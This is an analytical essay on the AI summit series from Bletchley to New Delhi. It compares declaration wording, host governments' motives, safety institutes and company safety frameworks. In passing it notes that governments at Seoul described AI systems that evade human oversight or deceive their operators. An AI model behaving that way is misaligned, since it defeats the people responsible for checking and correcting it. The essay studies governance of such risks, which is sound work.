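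Few of the critics want the summits to exclude catastrophic risk in favour of immediate harms. In a joint statement released by the Royal Academy of Engineering after Bletchley, Britain's four national academies asked for systems to deal with both AI's immediate effects on people's livelihoods and longer-term concerns about existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the academies might disagree about whether one meeting can do both well.

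### Companies that help write the rules

The civil society guests at Bletchley insisted that companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". They worry that officials know less about frontier models than the firms that build them, and so turn to those firms for advice. The firms then help decide which dangers matter, how to measure them and what counts as an adequate precaution. Even without lobbying or bad faith, the resulting rules are likely to suit companies that already have large safety teams and to overlook harms from their ordinary business. The communiqué's signatories warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts could concentrate power further and produce "regulatory mechanisms not fit for purpose".

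Later summits also held closed sessions like Bletchley's testing session. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that signed both 2023 texts, has since complained that hosts consistently reserve the second day of a summit for closed meetings between governments and industry.

Governments need companies at the summits because nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's help. The communiqué offers a workable arrangement. Its signatories wanted regulators and researchers to set the terms on which independent evaluators get access to data and systems, and wanted research kept free of industry influence. A narrow summit could adopt this arrangement without inviting anyone else.

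A broad summit can also leave companies with too much influence. Hickok and colleagues say the summits often resemble trade shows, and that the lasting image of New Delhi was Modi holding hands with mostly American technology executives. Alanoca and Okolo note that technology companies supplied almost half the speakers at the 2025 AI for Good summit, which a UN agency runs. They also relay a warning from the journalist Karen Hao that companies can co-opt words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation" and make them meaningless. This complaint is therefore more about the balance between companies and their critics than about the size of the meeting. The signatories in 2023 could not have settled the empirical question of whether the leading firms gained from narrow summits.

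### Evidence and allies from the rest of the world

The last claim, that leaving out most of the world weakens safety work, should appeal most to people who care about safety. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an article on global AI governance, lists fairness and the variety of AI's effects among the reasons for wider involvement. But it suggests that the strongest reason may be effectiveness, because only a global regime can catch bad actors who can move or hide their location. The UN advisory body adds that worldwide rules would help prevent a race to the bottom on safety and detect incidents that cross borders.

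The argument also relies on evidence from tests of AI models. Developers can edit a model to correct a false or harmful answer without retraining it. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) reports tests of such edits in eight languages: English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. Edits made in English often did not work in the three Indian languages, for which developers have much less training data. A safety fix made in English may therefore not protect people who use the model in other languages.

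Speakers in New Delhi gave examples that a laboratory in London or San Francisco might never come across. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking can translate literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss an emergency. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that her organisation works on 50 of them. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, argued that local organisations can find risks "invisible to lab-based evaluations".

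Sibande and the others were speaking at the launch of Rachel Adams's research network, which opened as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The Global Center on AI Governance, Adams's organisation, names the International Innovation Corps and a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras as further partners. The network has five projects for its first year:

- multilingual tests for AI models
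- a classification of gender-related harms
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- evaluation methods, applied first to effects on work
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers

None of the five is directly about mass-casualty weapons or loss of control. Thigo's idea of safety also includes environmental damage and misinformation, and Transformer reported that most developing countries worry more about getting access to AI than about catastrophe. Broader participation will therefore probably not bring more people to work on catastrophic risk without some persuasion first.

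Still, some people want both broad participation and a focus on catastrophic risk, including Niki Iliadis of The Future Society. Adams told Devex (*The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, 2026) that she did not see "why the technology can't slow down", which is close to what many safety advocates say. Encode Justice (2025), a youth campaign group, asked richer countries to help set up AI safety institutes in the Global South, as part of a plan starting with a six-month feasibility study. The clearest example is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference. It has one chapter on AI's major risks and another on inclusion, and it calls for a UN-centred system to deal with both. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the report, also warned against putting extreme risk and inclusion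 back into a single summit. The two positions are compatible if different meetings within one system cover different subjects.

The network may also produce evidence that a narrow summit could use. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) announced a Global South AI Safety Report, which will examine where existing safety frameworks fall short. The first edition is planned before the Geneva summit.

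### Do people accept decisions more readily when civil society takes part?

Much of the case for inclusion depends on the idea that people accept decisions more readily if civil society has helped to make them. The best-known test of this idea concerns climate talks. Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, ran three survey experiments with an international sample recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

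In the first experiment, participants chose a five-person national delegation to the next UN climate conference from a pool of officials and civil society representatives. According to Gampfer's summary, most chose two or three of each. Beforehand, some had read an introduction saying the talks should be transparent and representative, some had read one saying they should be effective, and the rest had read none. The introductions made no difference, so participants wanted civil society there, but apparently not for any of the reasons theorists give.

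The second experiment compared two fictitious delegations, one made up only of officials and one that also included representatives of an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. Participants rated how transparent and representative the talks would be, and whether the delegation could reach an effective agreement. The two groups' ratings hardly differed. Participants somewhat distrusted the business representatives and rated environmental groups, scientists and officials about equally.

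In the third, participants rated a delegation and then learned that its membership would change the following year. Ratings fell sharply on all three measures when civil society was to be removed and rose substantially when it was to be added. Participants cared much more about a change in membership than about the membership itself.

Gampfer concluded that governments would clearly lose support if they excluded civil society to make negotiations leaner. His results support that for climate talks, where inclusion was already normal. In 2011, 1,490 organisations had observer status, and 70% of national delegations included someone from civil society. The results do not show that a body loses support if it is small from the start. If they carry over to AI, Britain probably lost little public acceptance by keeping Bletchley's guest list short, and Switzerland would lose more by returning to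 a short list after New Delhi. It is far from certain that they do carry over, because most people have probably never heard of the AI summits, and online workers are not a cross-section of any country.

Organisations with first-hand experience may be harder to please. Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2015), in *Does stakeholder involvement foster democratic legitimacy in international organizations?*, found that greater involvement did not seem to lead non-state organisations to see international bodies as more democratically legitimate. *Does international pooling of authority affect the perceived legitimacy of global governance?* suggests that citizens judge such bodies by the quality of their procedures and results, and care little about how much authority they have. Hickok and colleagues' complaint is consistent with these findings, since the groups at New Delhi had many panels but little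 influence and were not satisfied.

### Who elected the campaigners?

One objection is that Amnesty International and the Ada Lovelace Institute are also unelected. *Civil society in global environmental governance* notes that many non-governmental organisations lack democratic legitimacy. It adds that weak agreements often result from a lack of political will, which better-informed campaigners cannot supply.

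The objection is a reasonable criticism of some of the language in the 2023 letters. Burke said that the signatories represented the interests of millions of people. This is fair for the unions, since the TUC's member unions had 5.5 million members and Scharpf lists labour unions among the associations that can govern themselves democratically. A research institute with a few dozen staff has no comparable claim and cannot consent to anything on the public's behalf, even if its knowledge is excellent.

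Buchanan and Keohane avoid the difficulty by giving outside organisations the job of monitoring. These organisations collect information about a global body, check its claims and explain its conduct to the public, while national legislatures impose any penalties. Monitors, like auditors, need to be independent and competent, but they don't need to be elected. No single group has to be representative, because different groups watch different things and officials can't predict which of them will piece the information together.

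This answer weakens the campaigners' demand, made in the letter, for an "equal seat at the table", because a monitor has a much stronger claim to documents, published commitments and the chance to question officials than to an equal seat. It is also awkward for the companies, which are just as unelected and have a direct financial interest in the outcome. At Bletchley, ten of them sat with the leaders while the monitors waited outside.

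## Why catastrophic risk lost its place on the agenda

Widening the summits may not have pushed catastrophic risk off the agenda. Safety advocates and advocates of inclusion often assume it did, though they disagree about whether the change was for the better. A government that had lost interest in catastrophic risk might also have wanted a bigger summit for other reasons, in which case the longer guest list would not have caused the change of subject. The texts that governments signed and the order of events help to separate these explanations.

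### The wording of the declarations

The Bletchley signatories said frontier AI could cause harm in two ways. People might misuse the models, or the models might have "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means roughly that a system does something its makers did not want.

Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more specific about weapons and about systems that evade human oversight. The ministers also aimed to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the French summit.

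The Paris statement does not mention thresholds, weapons or loss of control. It uses the word "safety" four times: twice in praise of the earlier summits, once in the stock phrase "Trust and Safety", and once in a long list with gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property.

Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, correctly claimed that the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi Declaration. The text that the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) contains neither word, nor the adjective "safe". The closest wording is a clause about "security aspects" in the paragraph on secure and trusted AI.

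That clause closely resembles a sentence from Bletchley. In 2023 governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was especially urgent. In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" remained important. If the drafters adapted the older sentence, they replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and removed the urgency. The resemblance could be a coincidence, since diplomats often reuse such phrases.

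The counts below cover the body and section headings of each text, without its title. They include "risks" and "risk-based" but not "safe".

| Text | Signatories | "Risk" | "Safety" | Severe risk and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, at the summit | 18 | 12 | Possible "catastrophic" harm; misuse and problems of control |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 4 | 8 | Neither described; leaders note the companies' safety commitments |
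| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 22 | 20 | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight; thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 1 | 4 | Neither; the one risk named is to information integrity |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and one UN agency in the embassy's list; 90 countries in the Indian foreign ministry's later one | 0 | 0 | Neither; one clause on "security aspects" |

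Length does not explain the pattern, because the Paris and New Delhi texts are both slightly longer than the Seoul leaders' declaration. But word counts are a crude measure, because a government can work on a danger without using the usual word for it. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The New Delhi working group's collection of testing tools appears in the declaration as the Trusted AI Commons. However, the New Delhi signatories did not describe weapons or loss of control in any other words, so more than the vocabulary changed.

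### Who signed and when

Most of the governments that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley in 2023 later signed weaker texts in Paris and New Delhi. One might expect them to have resisted if newcomers had pushed the subject out. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 also signed in Paris two years later, although that text left out catastrophic harm, and at least 26 endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The six that did not sign in Paris were Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United States.

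This evidence is limited because declarations need consensus. A few objectors can remove a sentence that everyone else would have accepted, and the others may sign anyway because they lose little by signing. A larger group has more possible objectors, but in Seoul the larger group signed the more detailed text. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which does not describe any severe risk. The next day, 27 governments signed the most detailed account of severe risk in the series. Part of the reason is surely that leaders leave detail to their ministers, but these governments, including Kenya, Indonesia and Chile, still agreed on language about AI systems that deceive their operators.

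The larger crowds of businesspeople, campaigners and members of the public had even less chance of changing the wording at the summits, because officials had finished it before they arrived. All the EU's member governments had voted to endorse the Paris text by the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). A year later, the New Delhi text was also finished early. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated on 10 February 2026, contains a draft in which the paragraph on secure and trusted AI is exactly as governments adopted it, and the rest differs from the final version only in small corrections.

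*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about international work on AI in general. Many kinds of participant are involved, and the line between them and governments can look blurred, but states still decide on agendas, negotiations and the follow-up to voluntary commitments. Civil society and companies contributed to the working groups before Paris, so they had some chance to influence the result, but they could not have forced a host to drop a subject it wanted to keep.

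### What France wanted

France had moved away from catastrophic risk well before the Paris summit. Hadrien Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, reported in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024) that the French government had already "deprioritized" it. He was writing in July 2024, seven months before the summit and more than three months before the American presidential election. France had signed the Bletchley Declaration and, only two months before Pouget's report, joined the other ministers in Seoul in promising work on thresholds, while playing down the dangers at home.

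In a report that Pouget summarises, the French government's AI commission largely dismissed the risks from frontier models as hype. It suggested that governments and companies were using these risks to justify barriers that would protect the leading firms, most of them American. It pointed to an American order that required cloud computing companies to tell the US government when foreigners trained powerful models, and called the order an attempt to slow down foreign developers and help economic espionage. Pouget notes that the commission was unimpressed by the similar reporting duties the United States had put on its own companies.

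Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy on AI, led the commission and organised the summit. Shortly before the summit, she said there was "no evidence" at that time of AI systems escaping human control. She regarded 2023 as a science fiction moment that had passed.

France also had a commercial interest. Pouget mentions Mistral, a French company then valued at about $2 billion, and France's attempt to weaken the EU AI Act's rules for powerful models had almost caused the law to fail. Macron wanted a European "third way" that did not depend on the United States or China. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* describes the broader list of themes as a deliberate attempt to raise France's standing in the world. Even an approving commentary on the digital trade site eTrade for all says the French hosts steered the summit away from the safety agenda of Bletchley and Seoul.

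These aims explain both the size of the Paris summit and its subject, because a government that wants investors needs a big event with an optimistic message. CSIS says the large attendance helped France attract money to its AI sector. Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

Breadth may still have played a smaller part. Pouget observes that many countries worry most about missing the opportunities of AI, so a host that wants a wide coalition has good reason to talk about openness and innovation. A long list of themes also makes it easier to neglect one of them. Ignoring safety at a meeting called a safety summit would have embarrassed France much more than making safety one of five themes. But neither point means that France lost interest because of the size of the guest list. Pouget advised the French to broaden the discussion of risks without going back on what they had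 already agreed, and warned that breaking that agreement would antagonise allies. The hosts could have followed that advice and still invited a hundred countries.

### What India wanted

The Indian government was also open about its purposes. Abhishek Singh, who heads its national AI programme, told Transformer that the summit had three goals: to discuss how AI could empower people and promote innovation, to present India as "the service provider for AI for the whole world", and to work on widening access to computing power, data and algorithms, especially for the Global South.

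Singh acknowledged the dangers and cited Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post to one another, as evidence of them. His reason for giving them less attention was that two years had passed since Bletchley without the worst happening. This is a weak argument about catastrophic risk, because two years without a disaster is little evidence about the chance of one from much more capable systems. It is easier to understand as a politician's or an official's judgement about what would hold an audience's interest.

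Singh was also trying to persuade frontier companies to share data with governments on how people use their models. He wanted the data to help plan training and retraining for workers, which suggests that he thought AI's effect on jobs was the most pressing problem.

Chatham House gives a plausible explanation of that priority. India's large and successful technology sector depends on software and on business processes done for foreign clients, and AI could automate much of that work. The government therefore wants new business, as well as AI models trained on Indian data and hosted on Indian computers, so that India depends less on the United States and China. The summit served both aims. Fortune put the investment boost at $200 billion and described the week as "thinner on binding commitments".

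Chatham House nevertheless blames crowding for the lack of progress. It says that security and safety "vie for attention" with promises to speed up and spread AI, and that too many agendas would prevent the main summit from advancing international governance. Crowding is a reasonable explanation for what happened during the week, when ministers had seven themes to get through. It is a less convincing explanation for why safety was only one of the seven, because the host decided that before the week began.

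The case that other countries influenced the agenda is stronger for India than for France. India wanted to speak for the Global South, and most developing countries care more about getting access to AI than about catastrophe. If India chose its themes to suit those governments, the wish to include more states did affect the agenda. But India's own economic interests favored the same themes, so it is hard to know how much difference those governments' views made.

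### The American turn

Under President Biden, the United States strongly supported the British focus on frontier risk. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, and Vice President JD Vance attended the Paris summit three weeks later. "I am not here to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders, as RUSI's commentary reports. According to The Spectator's transcript, he added that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He said too much regulation could kill the industry, criticised European rules and warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments, a reference to China.

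Vance's speech on 11 February came too late to explain the Paris text, because the EU's governments had approved the wording five days before. Transformer published an even earlier version, dated 30 January, in *Leaked* (2025). Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, complained at the time that the draft had "absolutely nothing" about the global security risks of superintelligent systems.

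American pressure behind the scenes is harder to rule out. Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary cites a Times report that the United States had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently deprive it of control), AI's effects on the environment, or the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the UN several times, but not existential risk. The organisers ignored two of the three stipulations, which suggests that they did not much mind accepting the third. Perhaps they hoped that conceding only this point would win an American signature, but the United States refused to sign.

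France and the Trump administration also disagreed less than the speeches suggested. Macron told the summit that AI needed rules to move forward, but the German broadcaster DW reported that he too favoured cutting red tape. CSIS thought the American government clearly agreed with his move away from rights and risks and towards investment.

Britain refused to sign for nearly the opposite reason, because it wanted more on national security. Its government also said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. Downing Street denied it was following the Americans and said the decision was "about our own national interest", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously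 welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

Britain's later conduct makes the official explanation harder to accept. Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains less about international governance than the Paris text and no more about the harder questions of national security. Britain's objection to the Paris text would apply at least as well to this one. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, though two decisions are not much evidence, and relations with India may have mattered.

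The shift in American policy probably influenced the New Delhi text more than the Paris one. The New Delhi text does not mention human rights, the United Nations or diversity, and it deals with the environment mainly through energy efficiency. The United States had reportedly objected to similar subjects a year earlier. The words "risk" and "safety" are also missing. The text appears to have been cut until every major power would accept it. China, Russia and Iran also endorsed it, so the United States may not have been responsible for every omission. But the United States would be at any small meeting of leading AI powers, so reducing the number of countries from ninety to ten would not have removed its objections to safety language.

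American officials are still dealing with at least some of the danger from frontier models, but as a matter of national security and largely out of sight of other countries. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that sets up a classified process for deciding which models need special attention, and a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency share the lead with the Treasury.

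### Comparing the summits with other meetings

Four summits are not enough to establish how much broad participation mattered, because too much else changed along with it. Each summit had a different lead host. The meetings grew from 2024 onwards, the American government changed between the second and third, and the hosts' interest in safety fell over the same period. From Seoul to New Delhi, the number of times governments wrote "risk" would correlate strongly with attendance, but it would also correlate strongly with the date. A fairer test would need a broad summit with a host who was worried about catastrophic risk, or a small one with a host who was not. The 2027 Geneva summit might provide the first if the Swiss government wants to restore the subject and keeps participation broad. Until then, the evidence has to come from a few other comparisons.

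Seoul is the best evidence that a summit can add subjects without displacing safety. The organisers added innovation and inclusivity, and Pouget notes that they dropped "safety" from the name of the event. The ministers still wrote six paragraphs on safety, ahead of four on innovation and three on inclusivity. They also mostly kept the subjects separate. The word "risk" does not occur in the innovation section and occurs only once under inclusivity, in a phrase about disasters and accidents. However, Seoul had three themes while New Delhi had seven, and its co-host was Britain, which had started the series. Safety may be able to stay prominent beside two other subjects but not beside six.

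The G7 summit at Évian, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, is a test of whether a smaller format makes a difference. France hosted it, as it had the much larger Paris summit, and invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to join the G7's seven rich democracies. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce had a working lunch with the leaders. On paper this was close to what advocates of a narrow format want, although China was not there.

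Catastrophic risk was not among the main subjects. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on a safer digital world for children, with commitments on age-appropriate chatbots and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The other discussions of AI centred on secure supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, in their texts, although officials had updated its reporting system the month before.

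Some of this could bear on severe risks. Governments that share information about incidents may learn of a dangerous failure sooner, and not everything the executives said at the lunch is public. But the small guest list did not make catastrophic risk central to the agenda again. The far larger UN Global Dialogue, three weeks later, at least had safe and trustworthy AI among its themes. The result at Évian fits the view that the priorities of the host and the United States mattered more than the number of participants.

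Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on technology supply chains, is selective in a different way. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI equipment and rare earths, and held a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Ten more partners joined there, including Germany, the Netherlands, Chile and the EU, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The summit also produced a plan to track shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports.

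The Washington meeting was not especially small, since its joint statement had 35 signatories, more than signed at Bletchley. It is weaker evidence than Évian, because a supply-chain partnership is unlikely to spend much time on loss of control. But the American government chose both its partners and the subject, and it used that freedom to promote growth.

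## What the narrow and the broad meetings delivered

Signing a declaration is easy for a government, so it is fairer to compare the summits by what governments and companies did afterwards. Bletchley and Seoul achieved much more on severe risk than Paris and New Delhi. They led to a recurring scientific report, a new kind of public testing body in several countries, and a set of company safety policies with a due date. Paris and New Delhi led to more initiatives, most of them about access, skills and investment. But some of the early results would probably have happened without a summit, and others seem to have depended more on a deadline than on limiting who attended.

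### The scientific report

Yoshua Bengio's team finished the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, commissioned at the Bletchley summit, in time for the Paris summit. Shorter updates followed during 2025, and a second full edition in February 2026. The experts describe the evidence and leave policy to governments, so the report is not binding.

It is probably most useful to countries that have no AI laboratories. At a New Delhi session on the new edition, transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio chose AI agents as the change since 2025 that policymakers should watch most closely. People give agents their login details and internet access, then leave them to work for hours or days. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, explained her interest by comparing AI with aviation. Singapore builds no aircraft, but it runs a busy air hub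 and so has to care how others build and maintain planes.

The UN Scientific Panel has now published its own first report with the backing of a body open to every country, so a small meeting was not essential for producing one. But that report came out more than a year after the first full edition of Bengio's, which supports the safety advocates' claim that a small group can start sooner.

### Institutes that test AI models

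*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces Britain's AI Safety Institute to a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit. The government renamed the taskforce in September and made it the institute around the time of the summit. Britain would almost certainly have had such a body without the summit, though the institute is often described as a product of it.

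The summit did more to spread the idea of an AI safety institute. The United States announced its own in the same month as Bletchley, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues think the British preparations for the summit heavily influenced both. They counted seven jurisdictions with something similar by October 2024, including the EU, Singapore, Canada and France. Resources varied greatly. Britain had put around £100 million into its institute and hired dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

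The British, American and Japanese institutes test advanced models, research how to test them and help write standards. None of the three had regulatory powers, so they depended on companies for access. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. This was the main business of the closed session on the second day, the smallest and most senior meeting in the series. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024, six months later, that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access. Access has improved since, and at the New Delhi session the institute's director, Adam Beaumont, described testing models both before and after release.

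At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in an international network, as Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* reports. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", as Britain had done with its own institute. The members compare ways of testing advanced models and run joint tests.

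Starting the network small made sense because only countries with a testing body had anything to contribute. Araujo and colleagues suggested that it might attract more countries, particularly developing ones such as India, if institutes worked on AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

### What companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. They promised to publish a "safety framework", a policy on severe risks, by the Paris summit.

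AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which contains eight numbered promises. A company should assess its models for severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It should set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep its models below them, and say what it will do if a model crosses one. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it should not develop or release the model. Companies also agreed to report publicly on how they carry this out, with an exception for sensitive commercial information. The commitment on outside scrutiny is much looser, since companies only have to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public are involved.

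Most companies have written their frameworks as a series of conditions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". For example, a company might write that if tests show a model could substantially help a beginner make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without filters that block such requests and stronger protection against theft.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the count nearest to the deadline. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published a month after the Paris summit, counted 12 companies with a published policy, and the number was still 12 in December 2025.

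METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes the eight missing companies. Six had published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither was quite what the companies had promised. Mistral's absence is striking because it is the leading French AI company and the deadline was a summit in Paris.

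Nationality seems to have mattered. Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), none of the three Chinese signatories did. The promise had little visible effect on the Chinese companies, which is a problem for anyone who values the summits as the one place where China and the West could make agreements together.

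Publishing a document was only part of what the companies had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original 16 companies days after the Paris summit and found that most had failed on at least one component. Those that failed included Meta, which had published a framework, as well as Mistral and xAI.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the risk management organisation SaferAI, is the most thorough review. It scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low marks.

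Several of the weaknesses concern catastrophic risk directly. Stelling and colleagues found that mitigations for loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and that companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Most companies had almost no process for finding dangers that nobody had thought of. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Some measured their risk against that of competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together.

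The scores call for some caution because the benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by a member of the same group, and other experts might weigh the criteria differently. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies had written down, and a company could do more or less than it writes. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks. At that time, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

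The leading laboratories would probably have kept writing policies of this kind without the summits, since METR dates the first ones to September 2023, before either summit. But the deadline seems to have made a difference. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. METR had already counted 12 by March, so at least seven companies must have published in the first three months of the year, around the time of the Paris summit. Some of those seven might have published later without a deadline, but it seems unlikely that they were all ready at the same time by chance.

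That fits the credit Velasco and colleagues give to regular meetings. They also think the summits strengthened the companies' safety teams, which is plausible but hard to check from outside.

It is less clear that the size of the Seoul summit mattered. The hosts had secured the companies' signatures by the opening day, and having 60 governments at the ministers' session instead of 27 would probably not have put any of them off. The signatures depended on two governments knowing what they wanted from the companies and asking for it.

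### What Paris and New Delhi produced

Most of the concrete results of the Paris summit involved money. Besides the investment that President Macron announced, France and a group of philanthropies and companies launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, with $400 million. France and two UN agencies also started a coalition on AI's environmental effects. These were achievements by the hosts' standards. But companies made no new promises on severe risk at the summit, and the hosts gave little attention to an earlier promise that had just come due.

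The New Delhi summit delivered more. India and other countries co-chaired seven working groups, each of which prepared documents that governments could endorse separately. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, reports that 22 countries supported a charter on wider access to AI, 20 countries and UNICEF supported an alliance on inclusion, and 24 countries supported principles for retraining workers. India also produced a guide to managing AI's effects on jobs with the International Labour Organization. CPPR thinks this opt-in design suited a developing country as host, because nearly 100 countries could take part without agreeing on one binding text.

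Although about 90 countries backed the New Delhi Declaration, the summit's more specific documents had between 20 and 24 supporters each, slightly fewer than signed at Bletchley. The summit did its detailed work through fairly small groups of willing countries. The same method would allow a similar group to form around catastrophic risk if enough governments wanted one.

The Safe and Trusted AI working group came closest. Its main result was a framework for the Trusted AI Commons, the shared tool collection that the declaration commends. The Commons will also hold benchmarks and good practice, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, and contributions are voluntary. Free testing tools could greatly help regulators in poorer countries, and some already exist, such as Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies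 and civil society together, argued that tools would not be enough, because countries also need laws and institutions to put them to use. For example, a regulator that uses a free test to find a dangerous fault still needs the power to make the company fix it.

Companies made promises at New Delhi too, in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI among the signatories. There are two commitments:

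- to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their AI systems, as evidence of the effects on jobs and skills
- to strengthen the testing of AI systems in more languages and cultures

Neither commitment is about catastrophic risk, although Fortune called them "safety commitments". The second could still prevent serious harm, since safety fixes made in English often fail in other languages. It could even matter for severe risks, if people can get dangerous help from a model by asking in a language its developers have not tested.

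The first commitment gave Abhishek Singh, the Indian official, the information he had been asking companies for. It probably took them little effort, as Anthropic had been publishing similar figures since early 2025. Like Britain and South Korea in Seoul, the Indian government chose a request and used the summit to get companies to agree to it, though its request was different.

Companies that break the New Delhi promises will also be harder to catch. According to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, participants remain free to choose their tools and evaluation methods. METR could count Seoul frameworks because a company either had published one or had not. An outside group would find it much harder to show that a company had failed to "strengthen" its multilingual testing.

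### The White House Accord

The most recent agreement on severe risks came from a much smaller meeting than any summit. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX.

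The signatories agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of protection:

1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment with human intent, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor that checks the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

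All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, so much of the first layer was not new to them. The auditing is a bigger step, because seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored zero on internal audit, and the Seoul text did not require an outside auditor. But the four layers leave out the strongest Seoul promise, which was to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot reduce.

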